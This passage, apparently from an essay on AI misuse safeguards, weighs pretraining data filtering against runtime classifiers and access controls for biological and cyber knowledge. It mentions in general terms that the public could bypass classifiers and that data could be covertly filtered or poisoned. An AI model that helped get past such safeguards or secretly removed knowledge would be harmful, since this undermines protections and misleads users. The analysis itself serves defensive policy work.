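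A runtime control can separate uses that rely on the same knowledge. For example, Anthropic treats source code and finished programs differently, and a data filter could hardly teach a model to search for faults in one but not the other. A developer can also adjust the boundary between allowed and blocked uses if it proves wrong. To recognise dangerous requests, a provider needs some model that can interpret them. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on forbidden exchanges, for instance.

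Removal also lets developers withhold information without users easily noticing. When a model refuses, users can tell that the company is withholding something, whereas a filtered model may just seem ignorant. *Position* warns that someone who filters or manipulates public data could influence models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. A government could use the same methods to remove knowledge of a massacre from models.

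This position depends on vetting the right people and on classifiers that everyone else can't bypass. It is weakest when vetted users and the public use the same model weights, as with Fable and Mythos, because a member of the public who bypasses the classifiers may get much of what vetted users have.

For rare biological knowledge, a developer could combine removal with access controls by giving the public a filtered model and vetted researchers a full one. Defeating the public model's classifiers would then yield much less. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that one technique can produce both models. Gradient routing, described earlier, might do so if the developer kept a copy of the model from before the reserved weights were deleted. In cybersecurity, where much of the skill seems to come with general programming ability,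 filtering the public model would probably protect much less, and the developer would still have to rely mainly on access controls.
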